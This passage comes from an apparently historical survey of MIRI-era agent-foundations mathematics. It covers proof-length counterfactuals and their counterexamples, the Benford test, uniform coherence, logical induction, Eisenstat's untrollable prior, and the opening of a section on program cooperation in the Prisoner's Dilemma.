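One participant in the comment thread defended the conjecture's verdict, suggesting that the agent might consistently reason that choosing the risky action of its own free will would cause PA to be inconsistent, and so cause the agent to receive nothing. The participant mostly did not believe this, but thought it made the counterfactual slightly more legitimate.

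Eisenstat had considered something similar. People at the workshop had discussed whether counterfactuals depend on a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us action 1 leads to 10. A reasoner confined to PA does not know this, so perhaps the right answer for it is 0. He objected that ignorance should leave the reasoner without an answer, but PA yields a definite one. It also yields a mechanism that nobody had put into the problem, by which the agent's choice determines whether arithmetic is consistent. When he first posted the example, he found this very odd and admitted he had no good feel for why the proof worked.

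By the time he wrote the longer post, he had an explanation, which concerns line 2 of the argument above. The proof assumes A = 1 and infers that the agent's search must have succeeded. But the search causes the action, so the proof reasons from an effect to its cause. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* he calls this step "causally backwards". The step is logically valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1.

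He compared the problem with how interventions work in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if somebody forced a sprinkler on, one cuts the arrows leading into the sprinkler and lets the change spread only along the arrows leading out. One can then infer that the lawn would be wet, but not that the weather was dry, even though dry weather might have led someone to switch the sprinkler on. Eisenstat's example shows that logic has no equivalent of this cut, because an implication holds or fails regardless of which side is the cause.

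Another participant had suggested at the workshop that the researchers check their counterfactuals against three axioms for causal models, published by David Galles and Judea Pearl in 1998. The follow-up post, *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015), translates "y would hold if x did" as □(x → y), without comparing proof lengths. Two of the axioms always hold under this translation. Effectiveness requires that x would hold if x did. Compositionality requires that if w would hold given x, then supposing w along with x changes nothing else.

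The remaining axiom, reversibility, concerns loops. If x and w together would give y, and x and y together would give w, then x alone should give y. The post's author had told the workshop that this axiom failed, but working through the logic more carefully showed that it holds when PA proves that x implies at least one of y and w. This condition is necessary only when both of the axiom's premises hold, since otherwise the axiom is trivially true, though the post presents it as necessary in every case. A reader argued that failures of reversibility might even be desirable, because a causal loop can have more than one stable state.

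Passing such tests gives limited reassurance. □(A = 1 → U = 0) and its relatives satisfy the two axioms that always hold, but so does everything else PA proves, so satisfying them does not rule out an implication that runs backwards. Eisenstat later recalled that the group had tried to interpret the conjecture in terms of causal networks while it still looked plausible, but had not quite succeeded.

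### Fallenstein's related example

Fallenstein questioned a step in Eisenstat's first version that seemed to need PA to be sound, when Eisenstat had assumed only that it was consistent. The agent in that version followed a "chicken rule", which tells an agent to immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Eisenstat supplied the missing argument. If PA proved A ≠ 1, it could also prove that this proof exists, and hence that the rule would make the agent take action 1. PA would then prove A = 1 as well, so it would be inconsistent. The simplified example avoids the issue because its agent has no chicken rule.

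Fallenstein also noticed that one of her own examples refuted the conjecture. She had already posted the example on the forum to illustrate a problem with modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory written in the logic of provability. In the example, action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields 0. The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff under consideration.

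An agent that took action 1 would receive 10. Modal UDT takes action 2, and PA proves that it would have received 0 by taking action 1. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the sentence Q, defined as A = 1 → □(A ≠ 1).

1. Suppose □Q. By the rules of the universe, action 1 pays 0 whenever □(A ≠ 1) holds, so □(A = 1 → U = 0).
2. Now suppose A = 1. The agent takes action 1 only after proving that it pays 10 or that it pays 5, so □(A = 1 → U = 10) or □(A = 1 → U = 5).
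3. Either of these conflicts with line 1 unless A ≠ 1, and PA can see the conflict, so □(A ≠ 1).
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that PA ⊢ □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ Q, and therefore PA ⊢ A = 1 → U = 0.

PA does not prove A ≠ 1. If it did, A = 1 → U = 10 would be vacuously provable, and the agent would find that proof first and take action 1 after all. So PA does not prove A = 1 → U ≠ 0 either, since together with line 4 that would give A ≠ 1. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong counterfactual again.

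Fallenstein pointed out that the agent gets little warning. In some problems PA cannot settle what an action would lead to, and an agent can recognise that it lacks the information to choose well. Here PA assigns exactly one payoff to each action, so nothing seems wrong. The example also matters for judging the failed search at the workshop, because Fallenstein had taken part and a counterexample was already on the forum, in a post about something else, by the time Eisenstat announced his discovery.

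### LaVictoire's revival

At another MIRI workshop, from 28 to 30 August 2015, LaVictoire discussed a repair with Jonathan Lee of Cambridge and Holger Dell of Saarland University. He published it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. For a set of axioms S and a sentence φ, let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. LaVictoire defined the valuation

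ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ)),

and read it as something like the probability that φ would hold if S did. If φ has a proof of 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, the valuation of φ is 0.99. If S proves φ and does not prove ¬φ, it is 1. The interesting cases are those in which S is inconsistent and proves both.

To handle Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire added two axioms to PA, that PA is consistent and that A = 1. The resulting theory is inconsistent, because PA with the consistency axiom proves that the agent takes action 2. But U = 10 follows almost immediately from the definition of U, while the shortest proof of U = 0 that he could find requires proving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So U = 10 gets a valuation near 1, as it should, and he thought the same reasoning handled Fallenstein's example. He acknowledged that he might have missed a much shorter proof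 of U = 0.

The revived conjecture generalises this move. PA+N denotes PA strengthened by N successive layers of consistency axioms. Under the conjecture, for modal agents in universes that provability logic can describe, the correct counterfactuals "if A = a, then U = u" are those for which U = u has a high valuation from PA+N and the axiom A = a, once N is large enough. LaVictoire wrote that he was "not very confident that this is true as stated". He hoped that a counterexample would be enlightening or that an improved valuation would be useful.

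One attractive property of the valuation was that two incompatible payoffs could never both have valuations near 1. Suppose the shortest contradiction from S has length L. Proofs of U = 10 and U = 0 combine into a contradiction, so at least one of these statements has no proof much shorter than L/2. Its negation has a proof no longer than about L, because anything follows from a contradiction. The statement's valuation therefore cannot be much above L/(L + L/2), or two-thirds. A comment on the post gives a precise version of this argument.

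However, the valuations are not always coherent. LaVictoire described a case in which φ should have a valuation of about 0.67, while the valuations of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to at least 0.79. The valuations also depend on how the axioms are written. Mathematicians routinely build on important known theorems, and a commenter observed that the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to find if one already has Gödel's theorem. Adding that theorem to the axioms does not change what is provable, but it shortens the proof of U = 0 and could change the counterfactual.

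Premises that quickly lead to a contradiction posed another problem. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since deriving the contradiction takes a very long proof. If 1 + 1 were 3, the proof of a contradiction would be so short that every valuation would stay well away from 0 and 1, which LaVictoire thought might be reasonable. Naive set theory was harder to explain, because mathematicians reasoned with it fairly sensibly before Russell found his paradox, even though the contradiction has a short proof.

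Eisenstat also refuted the revived conjecture. His new example uses an arithmetical statement X, unrelated to the decision, such that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some large L. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a proof in PA, shorter than L, that a yields 10, and otherwise it takes b. Such a proof would more or less amount to a proof of X, so the agent takes b.

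We add the axiom A = a and an axiom scheme stating that PA is sound. A = a implies that the agent found its proof, and soundness implies that the proof's conclusion is true, so U = 10. This derivation is very short, and it also works when X is false, in which case action a would really have given U = 0. A proof of U = 0 would have to establish ¬X, so it is probably long. This last step is only a plausibility argument, because the axioms are inconsistent and an unexpected shortcut might exist, but choosing an X unrelated to the problem makes one unlikely.

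LaVictoire's stated version used consistency axioms, which are weaker than soundness. The example still works if X is a statement such as "this program never halts". If the program did halt, PA could prove that from a record of its run. So if PA is consistent and proves X, then X is true, and the short derivation of U = 10 remains valid.

Both of Eisenstat's examples rely on inferring from the agent's action what caused it. One commenter on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* at first found U = 10 a reasonable conclusion in the second example, but withdrew the objection after recognising the backward inference that had refuted the original conjecture. The commenter then considered replacing the agent's code in the universe with the action itself, but this would miss other programs that depend on the same mathematical facts. The commenter finally decided that some reasoning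 from actions back to mathematics was necessary, and kept the revived conjecture as the best candidate available.

### What survived

Malo Bourgon wrote in MIRI's *2015 in review* (July 2016) that its researchers had explored approaches to logical counterfactuals based on proof length and "ultimately rejected them", though they still gave the idea some thought. He credited Eisenstat with showing both versions false. MIRI kept working on the underlying problem. A workshop in August 2016 concentrated on decision theory and the formal construction of logical counterfactuals, and according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), researchers began applying logical induction to decision problems that year. The review rated the year's progress in decision theory as modest, which MIRI had predicted.

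Eisenstat's first counterexample remained relevant after it refuted the conjecture, because it also rules out a popular alternative. PA proves A = 1 → U = 0. Any coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic that respects what PA proves and gives A = 1 a positive probability must therefore give U = 0 a probability of exactly 1 conditional on A = 1. Eisenstat later pointed out that an evidential reasoner with any reasonable prior over logic therefore gets this counterfactual wrong, just as a proof-searching reasoner does.

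Eisenstat was pessimistic about the most natural remedy, which is to arrange mathematical statements in a causal order and let influence flow only forwards. He thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. He also doubted that an order based on what the agent happens to know would work, because in some versions of Newcomb's problem the agent can see what is in both boxes and must still consider what would have happened if the contents had been different. A later proposal ordered theorems by proof length, treating a theorem with a proof of length k as an observation at time k.

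The intuition behind the conjecture has lasted longer than any of its formal versions. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* treats proofs as paths between statements. If a counterfactual premise lies closer to its natural consequence than to the axioms that refute it, a reasoner is likely to find the consequence before the contradiction. The post suggests that this could explain why logical inductors often give sensible answers about impossible premises when run only briefly, but its author got stuck before reaching a definition.

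Counterfactual induction is a variant of logical induction that assigns values to sentences directly, relative to a set of premises. It does this partly because traders in a logical inductor's market can cheaply distort conditional probabilities once the condition looks almost certainly false. The value of φ is at most roughly the length of the shortest contradiction from the premises and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest contradiction from the premises alone. A sentence therefore gets a low value if adding it to the premises makes the shortest contradiction much shorter. The values of φ and ¬φ must add up to 1, and logically equivalent sentences must have equal values.

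These values are not probabilities. The definition requires only that the value of "φ or ψ" be no greater than the sum of the separate values. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen. The definition appears to allow every group of one, two or three of them to have a value of about one half. The values of the four groups of three would then add up to about 2, whereas their probabilities must add up to 3. The post that introduced the method also contains an informal conjecture. Its author was "pretty sure" that suitable values always exist when the premises contain no contradiction detectable by propositional logic alone, but had trouble showing that the requirement on "φ or ψ" was compatible with the others.

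Counterfactual induction made proof-length counterfactuals better defined but not more accurate. If the premises are A = 1 and the PA axioms used in Eisenstat's first proof, they are consistent and refute U = 10, so U = 10 gets the value 0. Adding the consistency of PA to the premises, as LaVictoire did, should correct that case. But the example with the unrelated statement X then appears to fail as it did for LaVictoire, because the premises still give a short proof that action a yields 10, whether or not X is true.

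## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Garrabrant spent most of 2015 on logical uncertainty, where his questions had better outcomes than his conjecture about proof length. The work grew out of an earlier proposal that failed. By 2014 he had proposed building a coherent distribution by repeatedly finding a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but did not, and adjusting them. He conjectured that this process would converge to a particular distribution, and tried to prove it with Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong group. They gave up when they saw that some observations could drastically lower a probability, which convinced them that the proposal was bad. Garrabrant describes this in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. The conjecture counts as abandoned because he and Demski stopped caring whether it was true.

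### The Benford test

In August 2014 the two men visited MIRI, where they discussed what probability a reasoner should give to a claim about a digit far along in π. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a concrete test of how well a reasoner assigns such probabilities. It uses Benford's law, under which the leading digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, so about 30.1 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow the law.

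Some powers of 3 are too large for anyone to compute their first digit. Write 3 ↑¹ k for 3ᵏ, and let each further arrow repeat the previous operation. Then 3 ↑² 3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3 ↑³ 3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. A reasoner with limited time can hardly do better than assign a probability of 30.1 per cent to the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑³ 3 is a 1". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a test based on this idea. A predictor that works within a fixed time limit passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103 as n grows.

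The test assumes that no fast program can distinguish these first digits from independent flips of a coin with a 30.1 per cent chance of heads, a conjecture that nobody had proved. The original version, in Garrabrant's forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, made the same kind of assumption about another fast-growing sequence, the Ackermann numbers. He told readers who doubted it to substitute any sequence they believed to be pseudorandom. Little depends on the conjecture, because it only supplies an example.

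A predictor could pass by having the number 0.301 written into it. To rule this out, Garrabrant and his co-authors generalised the test to every "irreducible pattern". Roughly, a set of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if a fast program can recognise its members, and no fast program can pick out a subset in which the share of true sentences differs suspiciously from p. "Suspiciously" has an exact meaning. If a program W that takes K(W) bits to write down selects a subset, and r is the share of provable sentences among its first m members, then

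|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks just slowly enough for a truly random sequence to satisfy the condition. A predictor passes the generalised test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern, without anyone telling it which patterns exist.

### Why Solomonoff's method fails

One natural approach came from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which combines the predictions of all the programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Applied directly to mathematics, the method favours the program that works out every answer by brute force, which cannot finish in time. Garrabrant therefore added time limits. To guess the answer to question N, his version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* first computes the correct answers to a much shorter list of earlier questions. It then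 draws random programs, short ones more often, until it finds one that quickly gets all of those answers right, and uses that program's guess for question N.

He and his colleagues had a good plausibility argument that this would work. A program that does well in general but gives the wrong probabilities for the Benford sentences can be altered to answer "true" to those sentences with probability 0.301 and behave as before on everything else. The alteration lengthens the program by a fixed amount, while its advantage over the original grows with every further Benford sentence, so altered programs should eventually do better.

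The argument does not account for how the method selects programs, which is for getting all their answers right together. Let A(n) be the nth Ackermann number, and let t be the sentence "A(n) begins with a 1 if and only if A(A(n)) begins with a 1". If the two digits are treated as independent, t has probability 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579. When t comes up, no program has time to compute either digit, so the best policy is to answer "true" about 57.9 per cent of the time. The sentence "A(A(n)) begins with a 1" comes up much later, when there is time to compute the first digit of A(n). If that digit is a 1, a program that answered "true" to t can have a perfect record only if it answers "true" again, and one that answered "false" must answer "false". The method therefore gives the later sentence a probability of 0.579. If the first digit of A(n) is not a 1, it gives 0.421. The correct probability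 is 0.301 in both cases, because a program's earlier guess about t is no evidence about the first digit of A(A(n)).

A reader who had often discussed the method with Garrabrant doubted that the example worked as stated, since a program might remember its earlier answers and correlate its guesses more cleverly. In response, Garrabrant restricted the list of questions to these two kinds of sentence, and the reader agreed that the method goes wrong on that list. Garrabrant conceded that he had no proof for the full list of mathematical sentences. He also gave a cleaner example, built from bits that look like flips of a coin with a one-in-three chance of heads, where the method's probability switches between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of settling at 1/3.

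Garrabrant believed that the failure was general. He thought one could prove that any method fails the Benford test if it runs through programs, scores them by how many answers they get right, and samples them according to score and simplicity. The discussion ended without a proof or a counterexample, so this broader claim remained an informal conjecture. The expectation that the Solomonoff-style method would work was wrong, at least for restricted lists of questions.

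Garrabrant's workshop group had looked for a passing algorithm for about six months before he found one in March 2015. He called it "really hacky and ugly". The published algorithm looks for the right reference class for each sentence. For a candidate probability P, one program X proposes a class that contains the sentence, and another program Y looks for a subset of that class in which P is wrong. If the overlap of the two contains Q settled cases, of which a share F is true, the score is

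max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

The algorithm chooses the P that minimizes this score, assuming that Y is chosen to maximize it and X is then chosen in reply to minimize it. Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p. If P is close to p, choosing the pattern as X keeps the score below a fixed constant, whatever Y is. If P is far from p, choosing the pattern as Y makes the score grow with √Q for every short X. For late enough sentences, P must therefore be close to p.

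The algorithm does nothing to make its probabilities coherent, even in the limit. Garrabrant noticed that its successive probabilities for a single sentence did not obviously converge.

### Uniform coherence and the modified Demski prior

Demski already had a method that converged to a coherent distribution, but convergence alone is a weak requirement. A predictor could assign probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the program halts, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. In July 2015 Garrabrant began working on a stronger property, which he hoped would be a step towards combining coherence with the Benford test.

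*Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the mature definition. Mₙ(φ) is the predictor's probability for the sentence φ at stage n. The definition considers only sequences of sentences that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning the time to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The predictor is uniformly coherent if three conditions hold.

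- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0.
- If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If for every n it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The last condition implies that Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1 for any quickly generated sequence of theorems φₙ, even if the shortest proof of φₙ is far longer than anything the predictor could check by stage n. This follows from letting the other two sentences always be ⊥. For example, let φₙ be "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n". Each of these sentences is a theorem, so their probabilities approach 1. The predictor need not become certain of every true sentence, however, because the general statement that PA is consistent can keep a probability below 1 forever.

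On 14 August 2015, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant asked whether any uniformly coherent predictor exists, and whether one could also pass the generalised Benford test. A modification of Demski's method showed that such a predictor exists. Demski's original method, as Jeremy Hahn describes it in workshop notes, draws sentences at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(−length), and skips any that contradict or follow from those already drawn. The Demski prior of a sentence is the probability that the resulting theory contains or implies it.

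The modified Demski prior draws programs instead. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts the whole list if it is consistent with the axioms and with everything accepted before. No program can decide consistency in general, so the computable version draws 2ⁿ programs at stage n, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and rejects a list if it finds a conflict using proofs of length up to 2ⁿ.

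The predictor can assign probabilities to statements before it has proved or disproved them because it draws programs. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives the following argument, which is mainly Fallenstein's, for the condition about three sentences.

1. Some program w prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for every n. Its length is fixed, so as the number of draws grows it becomes almost certain that w is among them.
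2. Every sentence w prints is a theorem. Only an earlier list that contradicts the axioms could cause the process to reject w, and by a late enough stage the process has almost certainly found the contradictions in such lists and discarded them.
3. The process therefore accepts w's claim about φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ at stage n, however long its proof.
4. A program that prints only φₙ needs little more than enough bits to write down n, so each draw produces it with a probability that shrinks no faster than about 1/n². The same is true of ¬φₙ and the other single sentences. Among 2ⁿ draws they almost certainly all appear, and the process accepts exactly one sentence from each such pair.
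5. The accepted sentences then almost always include exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ, so the three probabilities add up to nearly 1.

Uniform coherence does not require a probability near 10 per cent for statements about individual digits of π, such as "the 10^100th digit is a 7", and Garrabrant and his co-authors had no reason to expect their predictor to give one.

### One method with both properties

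It was harder to find one predictor that was coherent and also passed the Benford test. Garrabrant suspected that his algorithms for the test interfered with coherence because they stopped analysing a class of sentences as soon as they met one that looked undecidable. In *Benford Test with Gaps* he therefore proposed a test with undecidable sentences mixed in. If a share p of the sentences looks randomly true, a share q looks randomly false and the rest are undecidable, the predictor's probabilities should end up between p and 1 − q.

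He proved that no predictor can always converge to the exact value p/(p + q), the share of true sentences among the decidable ones. Suppose the three kinds of sentence are equally common, so that this share is 1/2. Now replace the nth undecidable sentence with "the original sentence is true, or this predictor gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If the predictor goes below 3/5 infinitely often, all the replaced sentences are true, so the share becomes 2/3 and the predictor does not converge to it. If the predictor goes below 3/5 only finitely often, nearly all the replaced sentences stay undecidable, so the share is still 1/2 and the predictor again fails to converge to it.

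In April 2016 MIRI announced two papers that solved the two halves separately. One was the work on uniform coherence, which the researchers later renamed "inductive coherence". The other dealt with frequencies and treated the predictor as a learner whose feedback can arrive after unlimited delays. Its algorithm judges forecasters on sparse subsequences of their predictions, chosen so that the outcome of each prediction is known before the next one in the subsequence. According to the announcement, the methods for one half did not seem to help with the other, and the two solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile".

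By then Garrabrant had already reconciled them. In February 2016, he noticed that both properties follow if no gambler with limited starting wealth can make unlimited profits by betting against the predictor's probabilities. One kind of gambler profits from a predictor that fails the Benford test, and another from a predictor whose limit is incoherent. He and Jessica Taylor showed the same day that such a predictor exists. They and their colleagues spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time were unsure whether to publish it. Someone relying on the public record would date the answer to September 2016, seven months late, and would treat the April announcement as evidence of what the researchers expected, though some of them already knew the answer.

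*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.4 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems day by day. A trader is a strategy, computable in polynomial time, for deciding what to buy and sell each day. On a given day, its holdings have a plausible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its plausible values over all days have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

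Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader may appear to lose money until the deductive process publishes the theorem, but only a finite amount. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so the market violates the criterion.

Both halves of the old problem give traders a way to profit. If the prices of two mutually exclusive sentences keep adding up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share of each and pay out at most $1. It limits its risk by waiting for the deductive process to reveal the conflict before repeating the trade. If the first-digit sentences keep trading at 40 cents, a trader that sells them in small enough amounts gains about 10 cents a share on average. A market that no trader exploits must correct both kinds of error for every pattern that a fast program can find.

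The construction has to deal with the fact that prices and trades depend on each other. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" shows the problem. If its price is below 50 cents, it is true and everyone should buy it; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. Taylor contributed the requirement that a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, an idea she knew from reflective oracles. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more of the possible traders, with limited budgets, into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has practically nothing to gain.

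*Logical Induction* shows that one method can have both properties, though it changes the terms of the question. Its theorem about frequencies applies to sentences that look random to any reasoner with the same running time as the logical inductor, a condition that differs from the 2015 definition of an irreducible pattern. No counterexample forced the change, so the right code is "proved after restatement". As with uniform coherence, Garrabrant had not said which answer he expected, so this counts as a solved problem but not a correct guess.

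Logical induction is far from a practical solution. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm wastes resources, has poor bounds on how fast it converges, and does not decide what is worth thinking about. They claim that it has twelve of the seventeen desirable properties they collected from the literature. One of the other five, growing certain of a universal statement after seeing more and more of its instances, eventually all of them, is impossible for a computable method that is also coherent in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short restatement of the criterion, still presents it as a "partial solution".

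### Theorems in a hostile order

A logical inductor does not revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Demski wanted a reasoner that did, because an agent that changes its mathematical beliefs in any other way may have an incentive to rewrite itself. He hoped that the reasoner could start with a computable probability for every sentence and condition on each theorem as it was proved. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), he showed that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can raise and lower such a reasoner's probabilities at will using only true statements.

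The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Let P be a computable assignment of probabilities that respects propositional logic and assigns no theorem of PA probability 0. Let φ be a sentence to which P assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. There is a theorem ψ of PA with P(ψ | φ) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise P(· | φ) would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that PA refutes. A program could then use P to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which a standard result in logic shows to be impossible.
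2. Since ψ is a theorem, so is φ → ψ. The adversary announces φ → ψ.
3. If φ is false, φ → ψ is automatically true, so ¬φ loses none of its probability. If φ is true, φ → ψ requires ψ, so φ keeps only P(φ ∧ ψ), which is at most half of P(φ).
4. The odds of φ against ¬φ therefore fall by at least half.

The adversary can repeat the trick with the updated probabilities. Ten such theorems take φ from even odds to 1,024 to 1 against or worse. Applying the same trick to ¬φ raises the odds of φ again. Demski compares the effect to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice that may make a person less confident in the axiom.

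An adversary can manipulate a reasoner's beliefs about sentences that have a proof or a refutation, and can leave it badly wrong about them until just before the answer arrives. The problem therefore matters even to someone who doesn't care what a reasoner believes about undecidable sentences. Demski worried less about adversaries than about reasoners that mislead themselves by how they choose what to prove next.

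He had hoped that conditioning on "ψ is provable" instead of on ψ would help, using a prior that accepts every sentence of the form □A → A for proofs in PA. He showed that this reasoner is vulnerable too, though for a somewhat narrower class of sentences. He then considered limiting the adversary's computing power, so that "successful trolls need more processing power than their targets". A reasoner could then protect itself by using more computing power for its probabilities than for its theorem prover. He wrote, "I think a result like that is unlikely, at present", but added that he had not ruled it out.

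Demski also recalled someone in a discussion at MIRI saying that the problem came from updating on information while ignoring its source, though he had forgotten who said it. A person shown only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the balls were picked at random. He had not found a good way to model this for proofs.

### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat found a solution that puts no limit on the adversary. Demski reported it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, relying heavily on Eisenstat's notes. The method assigns every sentence φ a sampling weight μ(φ) greater than 0, with the weights adding up to 1. It then draws an infinite sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃, … according to these weights, redrawing any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ appears anywhere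 in the sequence.

Up to this point, the construction is the Demski prior with a weaker test of consistency. Eisenstat's innovation was to treat the sequence as the order in which theorems are proved. When φ is the nth sentence proved, the reasoner conditions on "Sₙ = φ", which is stronger information than "φ is true". After any number of theorems, the next draw still produces φ with probability at least μ(φ), provided that φ does not contradict the earlier ones. So the probability of φ can never fall below μ(φ) unless the theorems refute φ, and it can never rise above 1 − μ(¬φ) unless they establish φ.

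A small example shows the limit of the adversary's power. Suppose φ and ¬φ have weight 0.1 each, and B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on are unrelated theorems that the reasoner does not yet know. B₁ and ¬B₁ have weight 0.2 each, B₂ and ¬B₂ have weight 0.1 each, and the weights keep halving. These weights add up to 1, so we assume all other sentences have negligible weight. The adversary announces φ → B₁, then φ → B₂, and so on. For comparison, an ordinary Bayesian treats φ and all the B sentences as independent fair coins and conditions on the truth of each implication.

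| Implications announced | Probability of φ, ordinary updating | Probability of φ, Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.001 | above 0.167 |

Once the adversary announces φ → B₁, a future draw of ¬B₁ would refute φ, so the probability of φ falls under Eisenstat's prior too. Each new implication adds another way to refute φ, but ¬B₁, ¬B₂ and so on have a combined weight of only 0.4. The draw that settles φ must be φ, ¬φ or one of these. So φ comes first with probability at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4), or one-sixth, however many implications the adversary announces, compared with only 0.1 from the general bound.

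Under Eisenstat's prior, the probability of every sentence also converges as the announcements continue. The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of PA, the limit is fully coherent with PA. A program can compute the probabilities at each stage to any desired accuracy.

Demski's theorems of 2016 still stand. They concern reasoners that condition on the truth or provability of a theorem, whereas Eisenstat's reasoner conditions on which sentence came nth. The broader suspicion that Bayesian updating on proofs could converge, at best, for well-chosen orders was wrong. Demski applied the word "unlikely" to a narrower proposal, in which the reasoner conditions on provability and the adversary has limited computing power. Eisenstat's result neither proves nor refutes that proposal. Saying that Demski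 called an untrollable prior unlikely would therefore misreport an unsettled guess as a wrong one. The forgotten remark about the source of information came closer to the solution, although Eisenstat's prior assumes that theorems arrive at random and is safe even when they do not.

The protection is weak for most sentences. Because the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For all the others, the bound does not stop an adversary from moving the reasoner's belief between 1 and 99 per cent.

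Eisenstat's prior also uses only propositional logic and cannot learn general patterns, such as that a certain program prints only theorems. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to add this ability. Appel's version samples programs that act as rules, each accepting or rejecting possible next sentences within a time limit, and drops the rules that conflict with the theorems announced so far. Appel described the expected benefits under the heading "handwaving" and soon found a difficulty. A sound rule can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation, so the prior comes to predict that the rule will eventually stop applying. In 2020 Demski gave another argument, which he described as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior richer learning, though a reader disputed one of its steps.

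Logical induction had already avoided the problem by giving up exact Bayesian updating. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying low and selling high. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must converge for any deductive process, including one that outputs theorems in an adversarial order. *An untrollable mathematician illustrated*, a drawn version of Eisenstat's result from March 2018, ends by calling logical induction "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty", but suggests that further work in Eisenstat's direction might give simple sampling processes more of the desirable properties.

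## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts that both will defect.

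The prediction that both players will defect can fail when the players are programs that receive each other's source code before choosing. CliqueBot, which several game theorists described independently, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Defectors therefore can't exploit it, but it also defects against a program that differs from it by one space. Around 2010, contributors to LessWrong were looking for a program that would judge an opponent by its behaviour instead, and their guess about what such programs would do held up.

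### Slepnev's puzzles

Vladimir Slepnev posed two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). In the easier one, a program checks every proof up to an enormous length, 3 ↑⁴ 3 in up-arrow notation. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. In the harder one, programs A and B have access to each other's code, and each returns 1, which stands for cooperating, if it finds a proof that both return the same value. This puzzle is a precise version of a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed in words.

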